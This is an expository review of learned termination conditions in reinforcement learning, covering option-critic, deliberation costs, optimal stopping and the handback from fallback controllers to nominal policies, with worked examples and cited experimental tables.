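# Learned termination conditions and return-to-nominal policies in reinforcement learning

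## Ending an exceptional behaviour: the problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent usually has an ordinary way of behaving, called the nominal policy. When something exceptional happens, such as a drone drifting towards a wall or a robot arm dropping a cup, another behaviour or controller, called the fallback, takes over. The test that starts the fallback is the entry condition, and the test that ends it is the exit condition. The handback is the return of control afterwards to the nominal policy or to a person.

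A programmer can write the exit condition, or the agent can learn it from experience. Either way, researchers have studied it less than the entry condition. As late as 2018, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues wrote in their paper on *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots, that existing designs had no principled and safe way to switch back.

### States, rewards and values

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the standard definitions. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the largest possible expected return, where the return adds up all future rewards and counts later ones for less:

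G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about 35% as much.

The state value v(s) is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. The action value q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent can compute these values exactly in a small problem, but in most practical problems it has to estimate them from the situations it has met, so the estimates are least reliable in situations it has rarely met.

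### Behaviours with an ending built in

Nothing in this scheme lasts longer than one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended it with the option, a behaviour that can last several steps. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination function β, the probability, in each state, that the option ends there.

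Once an option has started, its policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the option ends there with probability β(s′). Otherwise the policy picks another action, and the process repeats. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes the usual call-and-return arrangement, in which a higher-level policy chooses an option, lets it run until it terminates, and then chooses again.

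Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. The option can start only where the charger is in sight. Its β is 1 when the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight, so the same function ends the option both when it succeeds and when it no longer applies. A β that depends only on the current state cannot implement a timeout, because it cannot take into account how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and β depend on everything that has happened since the option started. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further forms of β, including triggers tied to particular events and learned distributions over durations.

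Researchers commonly assume that an option eventually ends. *The Termination Critic* (2019) formalizes this as a requirement that, from every state, the option's policy can reach some state where β is above zero. A fallback that violates this requirement can get stuck and never return control.

A fallback fits the definition of an option, except that its entry condition forces the behaviour to begin, whereas an option's initiation set only permits it to. The exit condition is the option's termination condition, β, and the handback occurs when the higher-level policy returns to the nominal behaviour.

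In practice, returning control may require many termination conditions. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), a language model writes short programs that play a video game in real time while the model waits. A program can return control to the model explicitly, for instance when it reaches a goal or encounters a scene it was not written for. Control also returns when the program stops or has sent all its actions. The surrounding software returns control when the screen waits for a choice, the scene changes abruptly, or a 120-second limit is reached, so the model can regain control even if the program never detects that it no longer fits the situation.

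### Why the exit is not the entry in reverse

The obvious exit condition is the opposite of the entry condition, so the fallback starts when a danger test is positive and ends when it is negative. This can cause what engineers call chattering, where the system switches back and forth at the test's boundary because the nominal policy pushes it across and the fallback pushes it back.

Desai and colleagues' surveillance drone uses one test for giving control to its safe controller and another for taking it back. A decision module checks the drone at a fixed interval. It switches to the safe controller if the worst possible commands could take the drone out of the safe region within the next two intervals. It switches back only once the drone has reached a set of "safer" states deeper inside that region. Between the two boundaries, whichever controller is already in charge stays in charge. Desai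 and colleagues let the programmer choose the width of this gap. A wider gap makes frequent switching less likely but keeps the slower safe controller flying for longer.

A stricter test for leaving an exceptional behaviour than for entering it is generally called hysteresis. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) bases the stricter test on distance. A measure of how far the system is from its resting point must fall below a set fraction of the limit that bounds the safe region. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) uses time instead, and requires the risk to stay acceptable for T seconds before a data-driven controller resumes. The delay prevents chattering and gives that controller a better state to start from.

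The danger that triggered a fallback can also pass while there is still good reason not to hand back control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up. The entry condition was a predicted collision with the ground. Once the aircraft is climbing, the system no longer predicts a collision, but that doesn't show that the pilot is awake.

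Exceptional behaviour is also hard to end because it leaves the agent in an unusual state. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, sorts such states by what has gone wrong: a wrong target, a wrong pose, a lost grasp or other lost progress, or a changed scene. The robot has to resume the task from there. A nominal policy trained on orderly runs has encountered few of these states, yet the decision to exit depends on how well it will perform from them. Desai and colleagues treat high-performance controllers as unsafe partly because they often misbehave in off-nominal conditions.

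One precaution is a trial period before the return to normal execution. In *FastHarness* (2026), a reviewer checks a robot's progress and can send it back to an earlier waypoint after a failure. Normal execution resumes only after the robot has reached the waypoint and carried out at least one more batch of actions, and the reviewer has then judged the recovery a success.

### Two opposite errors

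A false all-clear ends the fallback while the danger is still present, and a late exit keeps it running after the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues discuss the corresponding errors at entry, which are missed detections and false alarms. A missed detection, like a false all-clear, leaves the nominal policy in control in a dangerous situation. A false alarm has the same effect as a late exit, since the fallback runs when there is no danger.

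How much of each error a designer can accept depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16's system with elevator doors. An unnecessary manoeuvre in the F-16 is a serious problem because it interrupts a mission, and one pilot thought a single false one would probably make pilots turn the system off. With an elevator, a false alarm does little harm, since people can nearly always take the stairs, but the system must very rarely fail to detect someone in the doorway. Late exits do the same kind of harm as false alarms. One measure Hobbs and colleagues suggest for comparing safety systems is the number of seconds a recovery manoeuvre has control, and every second of delay at the exit adds to that number.

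With the same information about the danger, a stricter exit condition buys fewer false all-clears at the price of more late exits.

### The exit as a stopping problem

The mathematics of this trade-off is optimal stopping, the theory of when to take an action that ends a process. QuantEcon's *Optimal Stopping*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a firm that decides in each period whether to stay in business and collect its profit, or to close and sell its assets for scrap. An agent in a fallback has a choice of the same form. It can return now, or continue for one more step and then decide again. The value of its state is the larger of the two:

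V(s) = max { e(s), c(s) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here e(s) is the value of returning now, and c(s) is the reward for one more step in the fallback, which is usually negative because the agent spends time or fuel without doing its job. The next state is s′, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is the discount factor. Because V appears again on the right-hand side, the value of continuing includes the option to wait again or return at the next step. The best exit condition is to return as soon as e(s) is at least the value of continuing.

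In the simplest version of the example, the firm knows its scrap value, but the agent has to estimate e(s), the value of the nominal policy in a state that this policy seldom visits. The agent's problem also continues after the handback, unlike the firm's, which ends when it closes, so the estimate must cover whatever follows, including a new emergency and another fallback. The equation also assumes that the state contains enough information for the decision. If the agent cannot observe the danger directly, the state has to include a probability that the danger is still there.

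An exact solution works backwards from the last possible step, which *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) notes generally requires a model of the entire future. A simpler, one-step rule is to return as soon as returning now is at least as good as returning one step later. The lecture chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that this comparison is right when it favours waiting, provided an optimal rule exists, but can be wrong when it favours stopping. Suppose that stopping gives a reward of 1 now, 0 at the next stage, 2 at the stage after that, and 0 from then on. The one-step rule stops now with a reward of 1, although waiting two stages would give 2.

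The one-step rule is optimal in a monotone problem with a fixed last step. A problem is monotone if, once the comparison favours stopping, it continues to do so whatever happens next. This holds when the danger shrinks by the same fraction at every step. It may not hold when the danger stays level for a while and then vanishes, in which case the rule can end the exceptional behaviour too early.

### A worked example

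In a constructed example, an agent has left its nominal policy because of a hazard it cannot observe. Each step of waiting carries a penalty of 1. Returning carries a penalty of 20 if the hazard remains and none if it has gone. The agent believes that the hazard remains with probability 0.8 and that this probability halves at each step. It aims to minimize its expected total penalty, without discounting.

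If the current probability is p, returning now has an expected loss of 20p. Waiting one step and then returning has an expected loss of 1 + 20(p/2), or 1 + 10p, which is lower only when p exceeds 0.1. The probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1, so the agent returns after three steps. Waiting adds 3 to the loss and returning adds an expected 20 × 0.1 = 2, for an expected total of 5, compared with 16 for returning at once.

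If the real hazard fades by only 10% per step and the agent keeps its rule, the agent still returns after three steps, but the true probability at that point is about 0.58 and the expected cost is about 14.7.

| Steps waited | Probability if the hazard halves | Expected cost | Probability if it fades by 10% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 0.80 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 9.0 | 0.72 | 15.4 |
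| 2 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.58 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.52 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 5.5 | 0.47 | 14.4 |

This kind of difference between the situations in an agent's training and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. The agent's calculation is correct for the hazard it expects. It calculates that one in ten of its returns to nominal behaviour is a false all-clear, but more than half actually are.

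Using the wrong rule adds little to the cost in this case. A rule designed for the slower hazard has a threshold of 0.5, returns after five steps and still costs about 14.4, so nearly all of the extra cost comes from the hazard's persistence. The wrong rule adds much more when returning into the hazard is costlier. If returning into the hazard costs 200, an agent that expects halving returns after seven steps, and its expected cost against the slow hazard is about 84. The correct rule would wait 27 steps and cost about 36.

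Learned rules share this weakness with rules whose safety guarantees come from a mathematical model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

### Five views of the exit

Researchers disagree about where the exit condition should come from. Some think the agent should learn its termination function from reward, along with the rest of its behaviour. Others think the behaviour should stop when the agent recognises that it has achieved the behaviour's goal. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use a safety critic, a learned estimate of the chance of a later violation, and return control when that estimate falls low enough. Control engineers favour a rule they can prove, which permits the return only while the system is in its recoverable region, where the fallback can still guarantee safety. A final group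 trains a separate policy to decide when to switch between controllers or between machine and person.

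## Letting reward decide when a behaviour ends

An agent that learns from reward already estimates the return it can expect from continuing its current behaviour and from switching to another. It can end the behaviour when switching has the higher estimate, so the designer does not have to write an exit condition or foresee every situation in which a fallback stops being worthwhile.

The older approach was to find subgoals, which are useful states to reach, and train a behaviour for each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, argue that this scales badly because, in the worst case, learning to reach the subgoals takes as much data and computing time as solving the whole task. Training a behaviour only on its own subgoal's reward also doesn't account for how changing that behaviour affects the rest of the task. Their method requires the designer to set only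 the number of options.

Reward also puts both exit errors on the same scale. An agent that exits while the danger remains incurs whatever penalty the danger carries, and one that exits late misses work it could have been doing. As long as the reward includes both, the agent can weigh them against each other without a hand-set threshold. The comparison also covers what happens after control returns to the nominal policy.

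### Ending early cannot hurt when the values are right

The theoretical support for this view is a theorem about interruption that Sutton and colleagues proved in their 1999 paper. Take an agent that has some options and a fixed policy for choosing among them. Two values matter in each state s while option o is running:

- Q(s, o) is the expected return if the agent continues with o until o ends in its usual way, and then goes on choosing options as before;
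- V(s) is the expected return if the agent drops o now and chooses afresh.

If the only change to the options is that o ends at once wherever Q(s, o) is less than V(s), then by the theorem no state's value falls, and the value rises for every state from which the agent has some chance of being interrupted this way.

The proof starts with an agent that applies the new ending rule only to the option it is running and uses the old rules afterwards. If the agent never reaches a state where Q is less than V, everything happens with the same probabilities as before. If it does reach one, the old option would have ended there with probability β, for an expected return of V, and otherwise continued, for an expected return of Q. The new option always ends there, so its expected return is V, which is at least as high as the old mixture of V and Q. The same comparison applies to each later option, and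 repeating it indefinitely shows that an agent using the new rules throughout does at least as well from every state.

In one of two examples from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses a plane in small moves, using seven controllers that each head straight for a landmark and end on arrival. The best route takes 600 steps if every controller must run until it reaches its landmark. If the agent can interrupt controllers early, it cuts the corners and needs 474 steps. The shortest possible path takes 425.

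In the other example, a mass must move along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brings it to rest at 1, and another takes it to 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. If each controller runs until it terminates, the mass has to nearly stop at 1, and the trip takes over 200 steps. With interruption, it takes 121 steps. A fallback that ends only when a robot has stopped completely wastes time in the same way if the nominal policy could safely have taken over while the robot was still moving.

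The guarantee depends on the values being correct wherever the agent interrupts. Suppose continuing is worth 8.0 and the agent believes choosing again is worth 8.2, when it is actually worth 7.5. Interrupting then loses 0.5. For an agent in a fallback, V(s) depends on the nominal policy's value in an unusual state, so such errors are likely.

The theorem also guarantees an improvement on the old termination rule, but the new rule may not be the best one. Q(s, o) assumes that the option runs to its usual end, so the comparison ignores the possibility of continuing for, say, three more steps and then stopping.

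### Option-critic

The interruption rule needs options and values that already exist. Option-critic, the method of Bacon and colleagues, simultaneously learns the policy inside each option, each option's β, the policy that chooses among options, and the value estimates. The part that estimates values is called the critic.

1. The agent takes an action under the current option o and observes the reward and the new state s′.
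2. The critic corrects its estimate of what that action was worth.
3. The option's policy shifts towards actions with higher estimated value.
4. The option's β at s′ moves up or down.
5. The agent ends or continues the option according to β(s′).

To see how β should move in the fourth step, consider the value of arriving in s′ with option o running, before the agent knows whether the option will end:

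U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′)

The first term covers continuing the option, and the second covers ending it. The option advantage, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′), is the value of continuing minus the value of choosing afresh. With it the formula becomes shorter:

U(o, s′) = Q(s′, o) − β(s′) A(s′, o)

Raising β increases U when A is negative and lowers U when A is positive. With A = −0.2, for example, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.02 to U, the value of arriving in s′.

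A change to β at one state also affects the value of every earlier state from which the agent can reach it. Bacon and colleagues work this through in their termination gradient theorem. Write J for the expected return and ϑ for the adjustable parameters of the termination functions. Then

∂J/∂ϑ = − Σ μ(s′, o) × ∂β(s′)/∂ϑ × A(s′, o)

The sum runs over all pairs of states and options. The weight μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ with o running, with later arrivals discounted. The update moves each β in the direction opposite to the advantage, and gives more weight to the pairs the agent encounters most often. Bacon and colleagues describe it as a gradual form of interruption. Option-critic raises β a little each time the advantage is negative, whereas the 1999 rule sets it to 1 immediately.

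"The Option-Critic Architecture" tested its method in Four Rooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and a third of its moves sent it to a random neighbouring cell instead. After 1,000 episodes the goal moved from a doorway to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents that learned without options. Its options also tended to end near the doorways, which a human designer might well have picked as subgoals, although nobody had marked them for the agent. Option-critic with eight options also beat DQN, an earlier deep-learning agent without options, in three of four Atari video games.

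Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018), in *Learning Abstract Options*, extended the gradient to options that are themselves made of shorter options. A higher option can end only when all the options below it have ended, so a fallback with several parts can be slow to return control. If the part now running ends with probability 0.1 at some step, and the whole fallback would then end with probability 0.5, control returns at that step with probability 0.05.

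### Why the options shrink to single steps

Bacon and colleagues found, as they had expected, that their options grew shorter during training. An agent can always represent the best policy as a choice of single actions, as Klissarov and colleagues also point out, so reward alone does not favour longer options.

The shrinking follows from the sign of the advantage. If the agent always chooses the option with the highest value, V(s) equals the largest Q(s, o), so the advantage is zero for the best option and negative for every other. Learning can therefore raise β but not lower it. If the agent sometimes explores by choosing at random, V(s) is slightly below the largest Q(s, o) and the best option has a small positive advantage, but learning still mostly raises β.

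Errors in the value estimates also make options terminate sooner, and *The Termination Critic* names them as one cause of the collapse. If four options are equally good in some state, and the critic's estimates of them have independent errors of the same size, the current option looks best only a quarter of the time. Three updates in four therefore raise its β, although switching would gain nothing.

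*When Waiting is not an Option* reports that, without a countermeasure against collapse, the average termination probability in four Atari games quickly rose to 100%, so each option lasted one step.

An agent in this condition can still stay in a fallback by choosing it again at every step, but β no longer indicates when the fallback should end. The same comparison of values decides both entry and exit, and if two values are close, small errors can cause chattering. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) proves that termination learned by maximising return either adds nothing or can block exploration.

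One countermeasure is to use evidence besides reward. Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, note that the signal for learning β is often noisy or sparse, especially early in training. They train a separate network to detect change points, moments when the pattern in the incoming data shifts. Its training labels come from signs such as a jump in prediction error or an abrupt change in reward. An extra term in the training objective pushes β towards 1 at change points and towards 0 elsewhere. They report faster learning and higher returns than plain option-critic in Four Rooms and in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. The labels would need care for a fallback behaviour, because the data can shift as abruptly when a danger gets worse as when it passes.

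### A charge for every ending

The usual countermeasure is the deliberation cost, a penalty η that the agent receives each time an option ends. *When Waiting is not an Option* justifies it by the limits on an agent's computing power. Choosing an option may require slow planning, while following one already running takes little computation, so long options spread the computation of choosing over many steps. If an option continues with probability p at every step, the penalty averages (1 − γp)η per step. At γ = 0.99, this average is η for an option that always ends after one step, about 11% of η for one that continues with probability 0.9, and about 2% of η for one that continues with probability 0.99.

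In the termination gradient, the charge replaces A by A + η:

∂J/∂ϑ = − Σ μ(s′, o) × ∂β(s′)/∂ϑ × (A(s′, o) + η)

β now rises only where choosing afresh is worth more than continuing by a margin greater than η. Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments, and the deliberation cost gives that adjustment a rationale.

In one version of the formula, the values include all the penalties the agent expects to incur later. In the other, the agent learns its values from the task reward alone and counts only the immediate penalty. The second version is simpler, but it misses cases where accepting one penalty now would avoid several later.

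In a constructed example of the second version, continuing the current option is worth 8.0 and choosing afresh is worth 8.2, so A = −0.2. With no penalty for switching (η = 0), β rises and the agent becomes more likely to leave. With η = 0.5, A + η is 0.3, so β falls and the agent becomes more likely to stay in an option it estimates to be worse. β would rise only if choosing afresh were worth more than 8.5.

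If ending an option really loses the agent 0.5, for instance in planning time, the agent is right to stay, since leaving would yield only 8.2 − 0.5 = 7.7. If η is there just to prevent the collapse, the agent gives up 0.2 of return for nothing. When the current option is a fallback and the nominal policy is better, the agent leaves the fallback too late. Estimation error is another reason to accept a margin. If the estimates are often wrong by 0.3, a difference of 0.2 is weak evidence that leaving would help, and *When Waiting is not an Option* suggests that η can allow for such errors.

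The margin also reduces chattering. With two options, the agent switches between the nominal policy and the fallback only if the other one looks better by more than η. Otherwise the current policy keeps running, as in the drone controller of Desai and colleagues. But the same η applies in both directions, so it also delays entry into the fallback when danger is growing. A designer who wants a cautious exit and a quick entry would need a larger margin for ending the fallback than for ending the nominal policy.

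In the Atari experiments, a moderate charge improved the final score in all four games. These are the results for the version that counts only the immediate charge:

| Game | No charge | η = 0.01 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 535 | 880 | 854 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 4,700 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 395 | 421 | 430 | 363 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 19,805 | 20,100 | 13,490 |

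In Amidar, where the player moves along the lines of a grid, the agent penalised for ending options kept the same option along a line and ended it at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

The improvement depended on η. When the values included future charges, the score in Hero was 0 with η = 0.005 and 19,745 with η = 0.03. In Asterix it was 700 with η = 0.01 and 8,700 with η = 0.025. *The Termination Critic* calls the method highly sensitive to this parameter.

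η is difficult to set partly because it has to suit the size of the rewards. If every reward in the constructed example were ten times as large, continuing would be worth 80 and choosing afresh 82. The advantage would be −2, and an η of 0.5 would no longer stop β from rising, even though the choice itself would be the same. An agent that faces dangers of very different severity has a similar problem within one task, because a margin that matters in a mild case may be negligible in a severe one.

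### A charge that falls with time

*A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture* (Leal, Melchiades and Ramos, 2025) proposes replacing the fixed charge with η = 1/(1 + κ), where κ counts how long the agent has kept the same option and resets to zero when the option changes. The charge starts at 1, falls to 0.5 when κ is 1, and reaches 0.2 when κ is 4. With the advantage of −0.2 from the example above, β falls while κ is below 4 and rises when κ is above 4. This works like a soft version of a dwell time, which is the minimum time a controller must stay active before a switch is allowed.

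Leal and colleagues compared option-critic with a falling penalty against plain option-critic on four control tasks, with ten runs each. With the penalty, average reward during training rose from 329 to 415 in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and from 191 to 226 in Lunar Lander. For two simulated walking robots, it rose from 681 to 1,287 for the four-legged Ant and from 1,738 to 2,001 for Half Cheetah. In Four Rooms, the agent with the penalty also recovered faster after the goal moved. They didn't test a fixed penalty, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the penalty falling and how much from having one at all.

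How long a behaviour has been running is also weak evidence about whether it should end, since a fire may outlast any timer and a false alarm may be over in a second. The starting charge is 1 regardless of the size of the rewards. In a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, no option can be better than another by more than 1, so just after a switch nothing the agent observes can raise β. Leal and colleagues warn that the agent may become too dependent on one option, and they suggest smoothing the growth of κ.

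### A charge equal to what leaving would lose

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, set the charge by how much better the current option is than its best rival. *When Waiting is not an Option* had named missed opportunity as a direction for later work. The new method learns a charge C(s, o) for each state and option, and trains it towards this target:

y(s, o) = max { 0, Q(s, o) − the largest Q(s, o′) among the other options o′ }

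An option that is 3 better than the best alternative gets a target of 3. If some alternative is at least as good, the target is 0, so the agent loses nothing by leaving the option.

Ammoura and colleagues show why the agent can't learn C the way it learns everything else, by maximising its return. The return after charges is the task return minus the expected charges, which are never negative. With the agent's behaviour held fixed, changing C affects only the expected charges. These are smallest when C is zero wherever an option might end, so learning drives C to zero and the collapse comes back. The method therefore fits C to the value gap in a separate step, which treats the target as a fixed number.

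β now falls when C + γA is positive and rises when it is negative. The next table compares three rules for an agent that always chooses the option with the highest value, assuming that C has reached its target.

| Current option | Best other option | No charge | Fixed η = 0.5 | Value-gap charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 8.2 | β rises | β falls | β rises |
| 8.2 | 8.0 | no change | β falls | β falls |
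| 8.0 | 8.6 | β rises | β rises | β rises |

If the current option has the highest value, A is zero and C is the difference between its value and the next highest; otherwise, C is zero and A is the negative difference between its value and the highest. Apart from the factor γ, the sum of A and C is therefore the current option's value minus that of the best alternative. This means learning can lower β as well as raise it, and random errors in the value estimates no longer all push β in the same direction.

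This leaves no margin, so the agent starts to leave as soon as another option looks slightly better. Late exits are less likely than with a fixed penalty, but the rule does little to prevent chattering when the fallback and the nominal policy are almost equal in value.

Ammoura and colleagues tested the method with ten random seeds, that is, ten training runs that differed only in their random numbers. In Four Rooms, each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then took part in 100 test episodes. All of them always reached the goal. The table gives means and standard deviations across the seeds:

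| Method | Steps to goal | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| Plain option-critic | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Fixed charge, 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed charge, 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Duration-dependent charge | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 ± 16.7 |
| Value-gap charge | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 ± 1.5 |

The duration-dependent penalty produced by far the longest options and the longest routes, so making options last longer is not useful in itself. The value-gap penalty produced the shortest routes, and its options lasted only three steps on average.

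The Pinball experiments changed the task during training. Each agent learned the original layout for 250 episodes. Then either the goal moved or the obstacles changed, and training continued for another 250. Success means reaching the goal within 10,000 steps:

| Success rate (%) | Fixed charge | Duration-dependent charge | Value-gap charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout, 250 episodes | 92.6 ± 10.2 | 95.3 ± 3.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
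| Goal moved, first 10 episodes | 18.0 ± 38.2 | 15.0 ± 26.8 | 52.0 ± 27.4 |
| Goal moved, all 250 episodes | 87.8 ± 6.3 | 89.3 ± 11.0 | 96.8 ± 3.7 |
| Obstacles changed, first 10 episodes | 87.0 ± 30.9 | 74.0 ± 31.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Obstacles changed, all 250 episodes | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 96.1 ± 7.3 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |

Ammoura and colleagues suggest that the agent switches sooner after the goal moves because the old options lose value. As their lead over the alternatives shrinks, so does the penalty for leaving them.

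All these agents kept learning after the change, so the figures measure how quickly an agent adapts, not how well an exit condition works in a new situation without further updates. This difference matters in an emergency, when an agent may have to decide once, without ten episodes to practise.

The spread between seeds is also large. Each seed's result for the first ten episodes must be a multiple of 10%. After the goal moved, the fixed charge had a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 38.2, and only one set of ten such results gives those figures: eight seeds failed every time, one succeeded in 80% of episodes and one succeeded in all of them. By the same arithmetic, the fixed charge's 87% after the obstacles changed comes from one seed that never succeeded and nine that scored 90% or 100%. The value-gap charge's advantage is clearer after the goal moved than after the obstacles changed,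 because one failed seed accounts for most of its lead over the fixed charge in the second case.

The rival charges may also have been too small to matter in Pinball, where the reward is 10,000 for reaching the goal and -1 or -5 for each step. The fixed charge was 0.02, and the duration-dependent charge is at most 1. Unless the software rescaled the rewards, both agents using these charges were close to plain option-critic, which Ammoura and colleagues left out of this comparison. The results would then show that the value-gap charge works better than almost no charge, but not how it compares with a well-chosen fixed charge.

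Ammoura and colleagues note that their method works only if the critic ranks the options correctly, and that it is an open question whether the values and charges converge when learned together. They add that the learned charge can lag after the environment changes, because it is based on value gaps that no longer hold. In a fallback, the agent would then still incur the charge for leaving a behaviour that has lost its advantage, so it would leave late.

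## Ending a behaviour when its goal is recognised

A robot that has pushed a peg into its hole has finished that job, however much reward its other behaviours could now earn. Some researchers therefore train the agent to recognise when a behaviour has achieved its goal, and end the behaviour then. Option-critic instead decides when to end a behaviour by comparing two estimates of future reward.

A researcher can check whether the agent recognises its goal correctly by looking at the peg, labelling the state as finished or unfinished, and counting the agent's mistakes. The noise in value estimates that shrinks option-critic's options to single steps does not directly affect recognition. But someone has to specify which result ends the behaviour, and the agent has to be able to perceive it.

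### Predictable endings

*The Termination Critic* separates termination from reward but doesn't specify a goal. It starts from the idea that options are useful because they compress information. If an option always ends at the same doorway, a planner can treat it as one jump to the doorway and ignore the steps in between, but if the option might end in any of fifty places, the planner has to account for all of them. Good options should therefore end in a small set of states.

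The method measures this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Write P(x) for the probability that the option ends in state x, averaged over the states in which it starts. Training adjusts β to make this quantity as small as possible:

H = − Σ P(x) log P(x)

With logarithms to base 2, an option that ends in any of four states with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it ends in one of them 97% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The entropy is zero if the option always ends in the same state. Averaging over starting states matters because, in a maze without randomness, an option that always runs for five steps has a predictable ending from any one start but ends in many different states across all starts.

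To learn β, the agent keeps an estimate of where the option tends to end. After each run, it raises β at visited states that are more common endings than the state where the option stopped, and lowers β at those that are less common. A second term in the update corrects for the starting point, since a state that is a common ending overall can be a rare one from that start. The option's policy still learns from reward.

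In Four Rooms, where the goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes, the resulting options ended in small, compact regions. Option-critic with a deliberation cost learned the task more slowly, and its options tended to have a termination probability β close to 0 everywhere or close to 1 everywhere. In a separate planning test, sets of options with more predictable endings generally produced good plans faster.

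A fallback with predictable endings would help the nominal policy, which could be trained to resume from the few states where handbacks occur. But any single end state brings the entropy to zero, even a bad one, such as a drone always ending its fallback pinned against the same wall. In a small test problem, endings settled on the state that the agent visited most, provided that state's β did not start too low. *The Termination Critic* also covers only options that aim to reach a particular region, which excludes behaviours such as keeping clear of a moving obstacle.

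### A learned test for a finished stage

*ReinforceGen* (Zhou, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does name the goal. The system splits a robot arm's task into stages, such as grasping a nut and then fitting it over a peg. In each stage, a motion planner brings the arm to a starting position, a learned skill does the delicate work, and a termination predictor determines when the stage is complete.

The predictor is a classifier that receives camera images and the arm's own position readings and answers yes or no. To train it, Zhou and colleagues run the skills in simulation. The simulator holds the exact position of every object, so a written rule can label each moment of each run as finished or unfinished. The classifier learns to reproduce those labels without access to the exact positions. The table compares the success rates on whole tasks when the written rule ends each stage and when the classifier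 does:

| Task | Written rule, exact positions (%) | Learned predictor, camera images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nut Assembly | 85.8 | 84.6 |
| Threading | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Three Piece | 80.4 | 73.8 |
| Coffee | 93.8 | 92.6 |

Learned endings lower performance by one to seven points compared with the written rules. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless use the written rules in their main evaluations and when improving the skills with reinforcement learning. In that training, a skill receives a reward of 1 when the stage's ending condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the same test determines both the ending and the reward. As the skill changes, the arm reaches positions that were not in the classifier's training data. If a classifier supplied the test and wrongly accepted some of these positions, the skill would be rewarded for reaching them, and further training would make those movements more frequent.

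Missing a finished stage does less harm than declaring an unfinished stage complete. If the predictor misses a finished stage, the skill can keep running until the predictor detects that the stage is finished, and Zhou and colleagues found that this had little effect on performance. If the predictor declares an unfinished stage complete, the next skill may start in a state from which it cannot recover. The corresponding errors for a fallback are exiting late and signalling that it is safe to exit when it is not.

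A written rule can be exploited too. In the nut-and-peg task, skills trained against the original rule completed the grasping stage almost every time, but success in the following stage fell sharply because the grasps satisfied the rule without being suitable for that stage. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second network that estimates p(s), the probability that the whole task will succeed if the stage ends in state s. The system accepts an ending only if the written rule holds and p(s) is above 0.4.

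In Three Piece, the filter alone raised the success rate from 66.4% to 70.8% for a version of the system with access to exact object positions. With skills fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, the rate was 72.6% with the old endings and 82.2% with the filtered ones. On a real arm, the nut-and-peg task succeeded in 3 of 20 runs without the filter and 14 of 20 with it. A hand-written rule for stable grasps succeeded in 17 of 20, but a difference of three runs is too small to show that the rule is better. The system first carried out each attempt in a matching simulation and then replayed the movements on the arm, so these trials don't test recognition on a real workbench.

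Zhou and colleagues point out that the filter's p(s) is an action value, the expected result of ending now. The filter compares it with a fixed threshold, whereas option-critic compares the value of ending with the value of continuing. A fixed threshold suits a stage that can improve if the arm keeps trying. But if the situation is getting worse during a fallback, p(s) might be 0.3 now and 0.1 a minute later, and the filter would reject ending both times.

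### Timers, forecasts and success detectors

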